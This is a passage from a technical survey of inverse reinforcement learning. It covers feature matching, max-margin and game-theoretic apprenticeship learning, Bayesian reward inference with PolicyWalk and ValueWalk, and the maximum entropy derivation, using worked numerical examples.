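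The linear program was also fragile when the observer had to estimate the dynamics. Komanduru and Honorio generated thirty random problems with five states and five actions, estimated the dynamics from samples, inferred a reward, and checked whether the demonstrator's policy was optimal for it under the true dynamics. They repeated the test with seven states and seven actions. Ng and Russell's program usually failed. Komanduru and Honorio's own method, which looks for the smallest reward with $F_{a,s}R\ge1$ in every state, succeeded in almost all trials once it had enough samples. One likely reason is that Ng and Russell add up the separations, so a wide separation in one state can offset a separation of zero in another, where a tiny error in the dynamics is enough to make a different action better.

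### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Four years later, Pieter Abbeel and Ng avoided much of this difficulty by changing the goal. They asked for a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator, as judged by the demonstrator's own unknown reward. Feature expectations make this possible. Suppose the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. If a policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$, then

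$$\big|V^{\tilde\pi}-V^{\pi_E}\big|=\big|w^*\cdot(\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E)\big|\ \le\ \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\ \le\ \epsilon.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, since the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because $w^*$ has length at most 1. The argument works whichever weights are the true ones, so the learner doesn't have to find them, and the demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal.

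The algorithm for finding such a policy is close to Ng and Russell's third one:

1. Estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging the features over the demonstrations. Pick any policy $\pi^{(0)}$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu^{(0)}$.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, $t=\max_{\|w\|_2\le1}\min_j\,w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu^{(j)})$.
3. If $t\le\epsilon$, stop.
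4. Otherwise, treat $w\cdot\phi$ as the reward, solve the MDP for an optimal policy, compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a guess at the demonstrator's reward. Geometrically, it finds the plane that best separates the demonstrator's point from the points for the policies so far. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, solves the same problem. Because step 2 limits the length of $w$, it is a quadratic program rather than a linear one.

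When the algorithm stops, no weights separate the demonstrator from the collected policies by more than $\epsilon$. Some mixture of those policies then has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$, and a second quadratic program finds it. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start and uses it throughout. With $k$ features, a mixture of at most $k+1$ policies is enough. For any true weights, at least one collected policy does as well as the demonstrator to within $\epsilon$. The algorithm can't identify which one, but a designer can inspect the policies and choose one instead of using the mixture.

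Suppose a demonstrator chooses "sure" 70 per cent of the time, and the two features record whether the agent gets the coin and whether it gets the prize. Then "sure" has feature expectations $(1,0)$, "gamble" has $(0,0.1)$, and the demonstrator has $(0.7,0.03)$. If the algorithm starts with "gamble", the best separating weights point in the direction $(0.7,-0.07)$, which rewards getting the coin and penalises getting the prize. The optimal policy for those weights is "sure". The demonstrator's feature expectations lie on the line between those of the two policies, so the margin is now zero. The algorithm stops and returns a policy that chooses "sure" with probability 0.7.

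That answer earns exactly what the demonstrator earns, whatever the coin and the prize are really worth, but the weights that produced it can be wrong. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and the prize 5, so that the gambles were mistakes. The demonstrator averages 0.85 when 1 was available, and the learner copies both the good choices and the mistakes. The negative weight on the prize is wrong here. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee concerns performance and that the algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the underlying reward.

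### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations?

Each new policy is optimal for the current weights, so under those weights it scores at least as well as the demonstrator. In feature space it therefore lies level with the demonstrator or beyond, as seen from the closest mixture so far, and the line from that mixture to the new policy passes nearer to $\mu_E$. Abbeel and Ng show that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each round until it reaches $\epsilon$, which takes at most

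$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. They also describe a simpler version that needs no quadratic program while it runs. It keeps only one mixture, moves to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line towards each new policy, and uses the remaining gap as the next set of weights.

For the demonstrations, they bound the error in each average separately and combine the bounds. To come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's value with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

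$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. The number of states appears in neither formula, which is the main attraction of working with features. The guarantee is still very cautious. With 64 features, $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.05$, and an allowed loss of 5 per cent of the largest possible total reward, the formula asks for about 400,000 demonstrations. If the reward isn't exactly a combination of the chosen features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in approximating it.

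Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far less. They used a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature for each region. Each region had a positive reward with probability 0.1, and 30 per cent of the agent's moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations, and needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng told it which regions carried a reward. One rival method needed many more demonstrations. It copied the demonstrator's action in any state that had appeared in a demonstration and acted randomly elsewhere. Two others learned a single rule for each region, which did better than plain copying at first but was too crude to match the demonstrator. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since Abbeel and Ng's learner knew the dynamics and could plan with them, while its rivals only copied.

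Abbeel and Ng used a driving simulator for their second experiment. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. They then ran 30 rounds of the algorithm for each style and chose a policy by inspection.

| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Weight on collisions |
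|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The learner reproduced every style recognisably, though not exactly. For instance, the nasty demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, and the learner 32 per cent. No true reward existed in this experiment, so nobody could measure how much value the learner lost. Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, even though their theory doesn't guarantee this. The signs of the collision weights are sensible, but the middle-lane driver's weights are $-0.28$ for the left lane and $-0.51$ for the right.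 That driver used neither lane, so the data contain no evidence that the driver disliked one more than the other.

### Margins and games

Weights that fit one place may be of little use in another. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a robot to learn from example paths on several maps and then plan on a map it had never seen. They require each example path $y_i$ to beat every other path $y$ on the same map by a margin that grows with how different $y$ is:

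$$w\cdot f(y_i)+\zeta_i\ \ge\ \max_y\big[\,w\cdot f(y)+L(y,y_i)\,\big].$$

Here $f$ adds up the features along a path, and the loss $L$ might count the places that $y$ visits and $y_i$ doesn't. The slack $\zeta_i$ lets an example fall short, with a penalty, since human examples rarely fit any weights perfectly. Weights of zero no longer solve the problem without slack, because they leave every example short by the full loss. To train the weights, Ratliff and colleagues add a bonus for straying from the example, run an ordinary route planner, and shift the weights towards the features of the example path and away from those of the planner's path.

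Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on one example path drawn over a satellite image. When the path followed a road, the planner kept to roads in a different region, and when the path stayed among trees, the planner did the same. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict the robot's next step directly, which was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time but produced poor routes. This isn't surprising, because even at 85 per cent per step, the chance of twenty correct steps in a row is about 4 per cent if errors are independent. A trainer also labelled regions by hand as low, medium or high cost. The resulting cost maps looked right, but the planner did worse with them. Ratliff and colleagues aim only to reproduce behaviour and do not claim that the demonstrator has a reward.

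*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu, 2012) also learns from demonstrations, by adjusting the weights gradually until the optimal policy resembles the demonstrator's. This is difficult because most small changes to the weights leave the optimal policy unchanged. In the coin-and-prize problem, the policy switches only when the coin's value crosses a tenth of the prize's, so a small change on either side doesn't show the learner which way to adjust the weights. Neu uses a generalised derivative to handle the sudden switches, and handles the redundancy with natural gradients, which measure a step by its effect on the policy.

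Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected to copying mistakes. Under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, they point out, the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator "but also almost as badly". They assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never worse, and then set up a game. The learner picks a mixture of policies $\psi$, and an opponent picks non-negative weights that sum to 1 in order to make the learner look as bad as possible beside the demonstrator:

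$$v^*=\max_\psi\min_w\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\,\big].$$

The value $v^*$ is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. It is positive when a mixture of policies beats the demonstrator on every feature, and the learner then does better than the demonstrator whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does worst and solves for a new policy. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k\ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) replaced the rounds with a single linear program, which ran up to a hundred times faster and produced one stationary policy instead of a mixture.

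In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one demonstrator drove slowly, hit cars 2.23 times per second, and left the road 8 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behavior, while the game-theoretic learner drove at medium speed without collisions. The game-theoretic learner drove the same way with no demonstrator, so the improvement came from the designer's statement that collisions are bad, not from the demonstrations. A designer who isn't sure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but then $v^*$ is zero and the learner goes back to copying. The method also can't represent someone like Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver, who wants to hit cars.

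### Mistakes and leftover choices

Ng and Russell had named imperfect demonstrators as an important open problem, and their condition handles them badly. If someone chooses "sure" 99 times and "gamble" once, the condition implies that both actions are optimal, so the coin must be worth exactly a tenth of the prize. It would imply the same if they chose each action equally often. The lone gamble was probably a slip, but an observer can only infer this with a model of how often a demonstrator with a given reward slips. Feature matching also lacks such a model and reproduces the gamble one time in a hundred. Bayesian methods include one and use it to assign probabilities to rewards.

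Feature matching also leaves more than one possible policy. Suppose three roads lead to work, of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres, distance is the only feature, and the demonstrator averages 2 kilometres. Always taking the middle road matches this average, and so does tossing a coin between the shortest and the longest. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can return either policy, depending on the arbitrary policy it starts from. If it starts with the middle road, it stops at once. If it starts with the shortest, it infers a reward that favours distance, adds the longest road, and mixes the two equally, so it never takes the middle road. Both policies have the same value under every reward proportional to distance, but one always predicts the middle road and the other never does. Choosing between them requires a further principle, and work in 2008 used entropy.

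## How do Bayesian methods handle many rewards that fit the same behaviour?

An observer can give every candidate reward a probability and revise the probabilities with each recorded choice. Ramachandran and Amir applied this idea to demonstrations in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They argued that a typical inverse problem contains too little information to determine a single reward, and they wanted a method that tolerates mistakes and incomplete records.

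The method needs a prior $P(R)$, which is the probability of each reward before the observer sees any demonstrations. It also needs a likelihood $P(D\mid R)$, the probability of the demonstrations $D$ if the demonstrator's reward is $R$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each reward given the demonstrations:

$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}.$$

The denominator and the likelihood factors that come from the dynamics are the same for every reward, so they don't affect the comparison. The evidence for a reward is therefore how well it predicts the demonstrator's choices.

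### A model of mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. Given the reward, each choice is then independent of the others. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The likelihood rises exponentially with this value:

$$P(D\mid R)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\beta\sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i)\Big).$$

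The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions, and zero means random choice.

In their calculations $Z$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the reward. Later work usually normalises in each state separately, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) does:

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

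This changes the answer because the denominator depends on the reward. In the coin-and-prize problem, the 2007 formula makes the likelihood of one "sure" choice proportional to $e^{\beta c}$, where $c$ is the value of the coin. The prize doesn't appear in this expression, so watching someone turn down the gamble would reveal nothing about how much they want the prize. The later formula avoids this problem by comparing the chosen action with its alternative. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call the original likelihood an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach.

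Suppose the coin is worth 1, $\beta=1$, and the observer considers only two rewards, with equal prior probability. In one the prize is worth 2, so the gamble is worth 0.2 on average. In the other the prize is worth 20 and the gamble 2. The later formula gives:

| Prize worth | Probability of "sure" | Posterior after one "sure" | Posterior after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1/(1+e^{-0.8})=0.69$ | 0.72 | 0.94 |
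| 20 | $1/(1+e^{1})=0.27$ | 0.28 | 0.06 |

A single gamble would shift the odds back by about as much as one "sure" choice had moved them, so the lone gamble among 99 "sure" choices, which Ng and Russell's condition handled badly, has little effect here.

Under this model, behaviour can also be evidence against the zero reward, even though that reward makes every policy optimal. With zero reward, the model predicts random choices, so each "sure" has a probability of only 0.5. After ten in a row, the reward with a prize of 2 has a likelihood 25 times that of the zero reward.

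Other rewards remain impossible to tell apart because the probability of "sure" depends only on $c-0.1z$, where $z$ is the value of the prize. A demonstrator with $c=1$ and $z=2$ behaves the same as one with $c=2$ and $z=12$, or one who dislikes both the coin and the prize, with $c=-1$ and $z=-18$. No number of demonstrations changes the relative probabilities of these three rewards, which the prior fixes. Yet if the chance of a prize rose to one half, the first demonstrator would be indifferent, the second would prefer to gamble and the third would prefer the coin. The posterior keeps all three possibilities, so a learner can at least discover that the demonstrations don't determine which choice the demonstrator would prefer in the new situation.

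### Choosing a prior

Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. An observer with no relevant knowledge can use a uniform distribution between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ for each state's reward. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero is better. For planning problems with a few valuable goals and many worthless states, they propose a beta distribution with one peak at each end of the range.

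These priors treat each state separately. Ramachandran and Amir also tried an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, which links the rewards of similar states. They used it for adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. Once the player has the treasure, for example, it no longer matters whether a door is locked, so two states that differ only in the door should have similar rewards. In generated games, this prior produced rewards closer to the true ones than uniform or Gaussian priors did.

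Even a uniform prior contains assumptions. If the coin is worth 1 and the prize is equally likely to be worth anything from −20 to 20, the gamble has a 25 per cent chance of being the better action before the observer has seen any choices. Widening the range to −100 to 100 raises that chance to 45 per cent.

### Getting one answer from a distribution

Many uses still require a single reward, and the best one depends on how the user measures error. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, while the median minimises the expected absolute error, because moving an estimate away from the median is at least as likely to take it further from the truth as to bring it closer. After one "sure" in the example, the prize's value has a mean of 7.0 and a median of 2.

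Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner that has to act does best by following the optimal policy for the mean reward. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. In the example, the prize's mean value starts at 11, so the gamble is worth 1.1 and is better than the coin. After one observed "sure", the gamble's value falls to 0.7, and the learner switches to the coin.

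Such a learner can do better than its demonstrator. If a demonstrator chooses "sure" 70 per cent of the time, feature matching returns a policy that does the same. The Bayesian learner with $\beta=1$ instead treats the gambles as errors, infers that "sure" is better by about 0.85, and always chooses it. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's tests on random MDPs and mazes, their Bayesian learner outperformed even demonstrators who were close to optimal, though it was helped considerably by the demonstrators making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumed.

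### PolicyWalk

With more than a few states, nobody can calculate the posterior mean directly. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm that moves from one reward to another and spends more time at the probable ones.

1. Lay a grid over the possible rewards, start at a random grid point $R$, and find an optimal policy $\pi$ for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward $\tilde R$ at random. Compute the value of each action under $\tilde R$ for an agent that follows $\pi$ afterwards.
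3. If some action beats the one that $\pi$ chooses, $\pi$ isn't optimal for $\tilde R$. Repair it with a few rounds of policy iteration, which switches to better actions and recomputes the values until nothing improves.
4. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1,\,P(\tilde R\mid D)/P(R\mid D)\}$. Otherwise stay at $R$.
5. Return to step 2. After many rounds, average the rewards visited.

Step 4 uses only a ratio, so the unknown $P(D)$ cancels. Suppose the two prizes in the example are neighbours and the observer has seen one "sure". The algorithm always accepts a move from 20 to 2, and accepts a move back with probability $0.27/0.69=0.39$. In the long run it spends 72 per cent of its time at 2, which is the posterior probability of a prize of 2.

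Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and $N$ states, PolicyWalk comes within $\epsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2\log(1/\epsilon))$ steps. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink in proportion to $1/N$. They consider this harmless because rescaling a reward doesn't change its optimal policy. But if $\beta$ stays fixed, smaller rewards make the modelled demonstrator more random. With one recorded choice per state, the demonstrations can then change the odds between two rewards by at most a constant factor, regardless of $N$. Raising $\beta$ to compensate makes the bound grow exponentially with $N$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee fast sampling when the demonstrations are informative.

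The experiments used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and Gaussian rewards. One demonstrator had learned by trial and error but stopped before its policy became optimal, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk with a uniform prior recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. In a 16-state problem, the sampled rewards also resembled the generated rewards that had led to the same demonstration. Neither demonstrator followed the exponential model exactly, which makes the result more impressive, but Ng and Russell's algorithm was at a disadvantage because it assumes an optimal demonstrator.

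Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had less success with the method. They started the sampler from Ng and Russell's solution because other starting points generally did worse, and the results improved on that solution consistently but only slightly.

### Earlier methods in Bayesian terms

A third way to summarise the posterior is its highest point, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant, $\log P(D\mid R)+\log P(R)$: a score for fitting the demonstrations plus a score for being a plausible reward. Most earlier methods also maximise a sum of this form. In 2011, Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to describe them as MAP estimates with different likelihoods and priors:

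| Method | The likelihood is high when | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled paths | the demonstrator's value is close to the best achievable | Uniform |
| Ratliff and colleagues, without the loss $L$ | the same, with the shortfall possibly squared | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire | the optimal policy compares well with the demonstrator on its worst feature | Uniform |
| Neu | the policy's action probabilities are close to the demonstrator's | Uniform |
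| Maximum entropy (2008) | the maximum entropy model gives the paths high probability | Uniform |

This makes the assumptions easy to compare, but it is partly a matter of notation, since one can exponentiate any score and call it a likelihood. The first row also shows an old weakness, which is that no reward fits better than the zero reward, apart from sampling error, because the demonstrator's value and the best achievable value are then both zero. A uniform prior does not exclude the zero reward.

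Choi and Kim prefer the MAP estimate to the posterior mean, because the mean also averages over rewards that contradict the demonstrations. In their example, five states form a chain, and the true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. Moving right is optimal everywhere. The demonstrations include the correct action for every state, but the posterior mean still makes returning optimal at the left end. The MAP reward gives the correct policy.

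This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns average performance over all rewards in the posterior, not performance for one particular reward. The example also favours the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim centre the two Gaussian priors on the true values but allow only rewards between 0 and 1. This leaves the peaks at 0.1 and 1 but moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54. (With a uniform prior, though, the mean does even worse and the MAP reward still gives the correct policy.)

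They also compared the two estimates on grids of up to 1,024 cells, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate was better throughout. On a 24-by-24 grid with 36 features, its policy lost 0.16 in value, compared with 2.21 for the mean. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate's weights were further from the true ones than the mean's in all four settings where the sampler produced a result, but its policy was better in three of them. The choice of prior affected the weights more than the choice of estimate did. In the 36-feature problem, the correct prior reduced the MAP estimate's weight error from 4.45 to 0.83.

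### Reducing the cost

Choi and Kim's sampler gave no result for the problems with 576 and 1,024 features. Evaluating the likelihood of a candidate reward requires $Q^*$, which means solving the MDP, and a sampler may do this thousands of times. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), people in practice prefer maximum entropy methods because they scale better than Bayesian ones.

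Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this cost by reversing the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes a set of values $Q$ and computes the reward that would produce them:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

This takes one pass through the states instead of a search for an optimal policy. The values then give the likelihood and the reward gives the prior probability, with a correction for the change of variables. The calculation also provides a gradient, which the sampler uses to make long moves that it still has a good chance of accepting. To measure the effect of each change, Bajgar and colleagues built a version of PolicyWalk that also uses gradients. They report the seconds needed for each effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent draw from the posterior:

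| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, gradients make PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working with values gives a further 24-fold speedup. In the nine-state problem, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors, which allowed two explanations for why the demonstrator headed for a corner that ended the episode. Either the corner was attractive, or it was mildly unpleasant and everywhere else was unpleasant too, so the demonstrator wanted the episode to end.

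ValueWalk still took 2 to 19 hours on simulated control tasks that a 2021 method by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar learned in one to five minutes. Their method uses variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of drawing samples from it. But it keeps only one estimate of $Q^*$, so it becomes overconfident about the reward.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a joint Gaussian distribution to the values, which lets uncertainty about one value depend on another. They tested the method on 100 random 8-by-8 grids with five short demonstrations each. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states, compared with 52 per cent for the 2021 method. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, its policies averaged 71, compared with 75 for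 ValueWalk's. It also learned two Atari games from raw pixels and performed about as well as a leading imitation method that gives no measure of uncertainty.

An agent can use its uncertainty about the reward to act cautiously. In a small example, a short cut crosses a tile whose reward the agent has never learned. The short cut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2 under the mean reward, so the agent takes the short cut. If it instead subtracts two standard deviations, the short cut's value falls to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour.

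Another extension handles demonstrations from people with different aims, since a single average reward may fit none of them. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use a prior that leaves the number of rewards open. The sampler repeatedly assigns each demonstration to a new group or an existing one, favouring existing groups that are large and whose rewards fit the demonstration. It sorted 20 demonstrations from two simulated experts perfectly after 500 rounds, but still found three or four groups after 300. With three experts, it often confused them because different rewards led to similar paths. Running it on eight processors made it nearly five times faster but almost destroyed the grouping, a fault Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute to how they merged the results.

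### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists had already developed a similar model to explain how people infer each other's goals. For *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe showed sixteen people animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese. In one condition it always ran more or less directly, and in the other it first visited an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. Viewers then predicted its route from a new starting place. At first they all expected a direct route, but those who saw the detours became more confident of another detour with each animation. The model assumes that the mouse chooses actions by an exponential rule, normalised in each state, and gives simple goals a higher prior probability. Bayes' rule shifts belief towards the more complex goal as the detours accumulate. That goal, "reach the cheese by way of this spot", is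 non-Markovian, like the drying rule in the grid task. Baker and colleagues called the approach inverse planning and developed it in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* and, with three maze experiments, in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Because they wanted to predict people's judgments, they could test a prior by how well it predicted them.

### How much comes from the assumptions?

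Someone inferring an unknown reward usually has no such test. The obvious objection to Bayesian methods is that the prior and the model of the demonstrator's mistakes may determine the inferred reward.

Evidence eventually outweighs the prior wherever rewards make different predictions. For example, if an observer starts out 90 per cent sure that the prize is worth 20, five "sure" choices still raise the probability of the other reward from 0.10 to 0.93. When rewards predict the same behaviour, however, the choice between them always depends on the prior. Ng and Russell's non-Bayesian method also needs a way to choose among rewards that the data can't separate, and uses a penalty to do so. Arora and Doshi point out that the accuracy of inverse reinforcement learning in general also depends on the chosen features and the assumed dynamics.

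The rationality coefficient is a more serious problem, because it determines how much each choice counts as evidence. In the example with equal priors, one choice of "sure" gives the smaller prize a posterior probability of 0.52 if $\beta=0.1$, 0.72 if $\beta=1$, and 0.99 if $\beta=5$. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a prior on $\beta$ and infer it together with the reward. This works only if the scale of the reward is fixed, since doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Their reward prior fixes it by keeping rewards between 0 and 1.

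Bajgar and colleagues tested their 2026 method with wrong values for the demonstrator's rationality coefficient. Slightly underestimating it did less harm than overestimating it, and with few demonstrations, an underestimate worked better than the true value. They leave inferring the coefficient to future work.

A prior on $\beta$ can't help if people's mistakes don't follow the exponential rule at all. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses this problem in general terms. Ramachandran and Amir justify the rule only on the grounds that it satisfies their assumptions and is easy to reason with. Maximum entropy methods instead derive an exponential rule from a principle.

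## What does the principle of maximum entropy add?

Many policies can reproduce a demonstrator's feature averages, and some behave nothing like the demonstrator. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver whose trips over a month include 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges. A model could match both totals by driving in circles for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges on one trip, then avoiding interstates and bridges on all the others. To exclude such solutions, they applied a principle from statistical physics and chose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the measurements.

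### The least committed guess

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about an outcome. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Claude Shannon derived the formula in 1948 for the theory of communication. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student and in 1957 proposed maximising entropy as a general method of inference. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* includes his 1962 teaching example, a die that averages 4.5 spots instead of a fair die's 3.5. If the average is the only information available, the principle assigns a probability of 0.05 to a one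 and 0.35 to a six, and each extra spot multiplies the probability by the same factor.

The three roads to work make a smaller example. They are 1, 2 and 3 kilometres long, and this time drivers average 1.5 kilometres. All of these distributions fit:

| Short road | Middle road | Long road | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
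| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1.30 |

The last row, whose entries are rounded, has the highest entropy of any distribution with this average. The first row implies that nobody ever takes the middle road, which an observer who has measured only the average has no reason to believe. MIT's lecture notes *Principle of Maximum Entropy* make the general argument that choosing a distribution with less entropy than the measurements allow means assuming something extra.

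Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, adds an argument from counting. A set of 100 trips that average 1.5 kilometres could consist of 62 short, 26 middle and 12 long trips, or of 50 short and 50 middle ones, but the first combination can occur in about 150 million times as many orders as the second. If only the average constrains the drivers, a split close to the maximum entropy one is therefore overwhelmingly likely.

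That condition may be false, and Jaynes considered the principle most useful when its predictions fail. Around 1900, physicists found that a maximum entropy calculation by Josiah Willard Gibbs gave the wrong heat capacities. They later learned that the calculation had left out the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels. Likewise, if drivers never took the long road, an observer should look for a missing feature, such as a toll.

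### From averages to a reward

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the principle to whole paths. Their derivation assumes deterministic dynamics, so choosing actions amounts to choosing a path. (They offer only an approximation for random dynamics, and it can go wrong.) Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the total of each feature along path $\xi$, without discounting, and let $\mu_E$ be the demonstrator's average totals. The problem is

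$$\max_p\ -\sum_\xi p(\xi)\log p(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\xi p(\xi)\,\phi(\xi)=\mu_E,\quad\sum_\xi p(\xi)=1.$$

The standard way to solve it is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, $w$ for the features and $\nu$ for the total probability, and look for a point where small changes in $p$ make no difference:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_\xi p(\xi)\log p(\xi)+w\cdot\Big(\sum_\xi p(\xi)\phi(\xi)-\mu_E\Big)+\nu\Big(\sum_\xi p(\xi)-1\Big).$$

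Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(\xi)$ to zero gives $-\log p(\xi)-1+w\cdot\phi(\xi)+\nu=0$, and therefore

$$p(\xi)=\frac{e^{w\cdot\phi(\xi)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\xi}e^{w\cdot\phi(\xi)}.$$

The multipliers $w$ now serve as reward weights, although the derivation did not assume that the demonstrator was optimising a reward. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

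For the three roads, let $x=e^{w}$, the factor by which each extra kilometre changes a road's probability. Matching the average requires

$$\frac{1+2x+3x^2}{1+x+x^2}=1.5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 3x^2+x-1=0.$$

The positive solution is $x=0.434$, so $w=-0.83$ per kilometre, which gives the probabilities in the last row of the table.

The zero reward no longer fits, because it makes all three roads equally likely and predicts an average of 2 kilometres. The scale of the reward also matters now, since doubling the weight to $-1.67$ leaves the short road optimal but lowers the predicted average to 1.21 kilometres. The size of the weights therefore has the same effect as the rationality coefficient in the Bayesian model. If drivers did average 2 kilometres, as in the earlier example, the weight would be zero and each road would have a probability of one third. Feature matching alone did not determine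 these probabilities.

The principle of maximum entropy justifies the exponential rule better than Ramachandran and Amir's work did, but only as a way for an observer to make forecasts. Jaynes shows which probabilities to use when the observer knows only certain averages. His argument gives no reason to think that people's mistakes follow an exponential law, and the observer still has to decide which averages to measure and what counts as a separate outcome.

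### Observed minus expected

To find the weights in a larger problem, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the probability of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration, and its gradient, are

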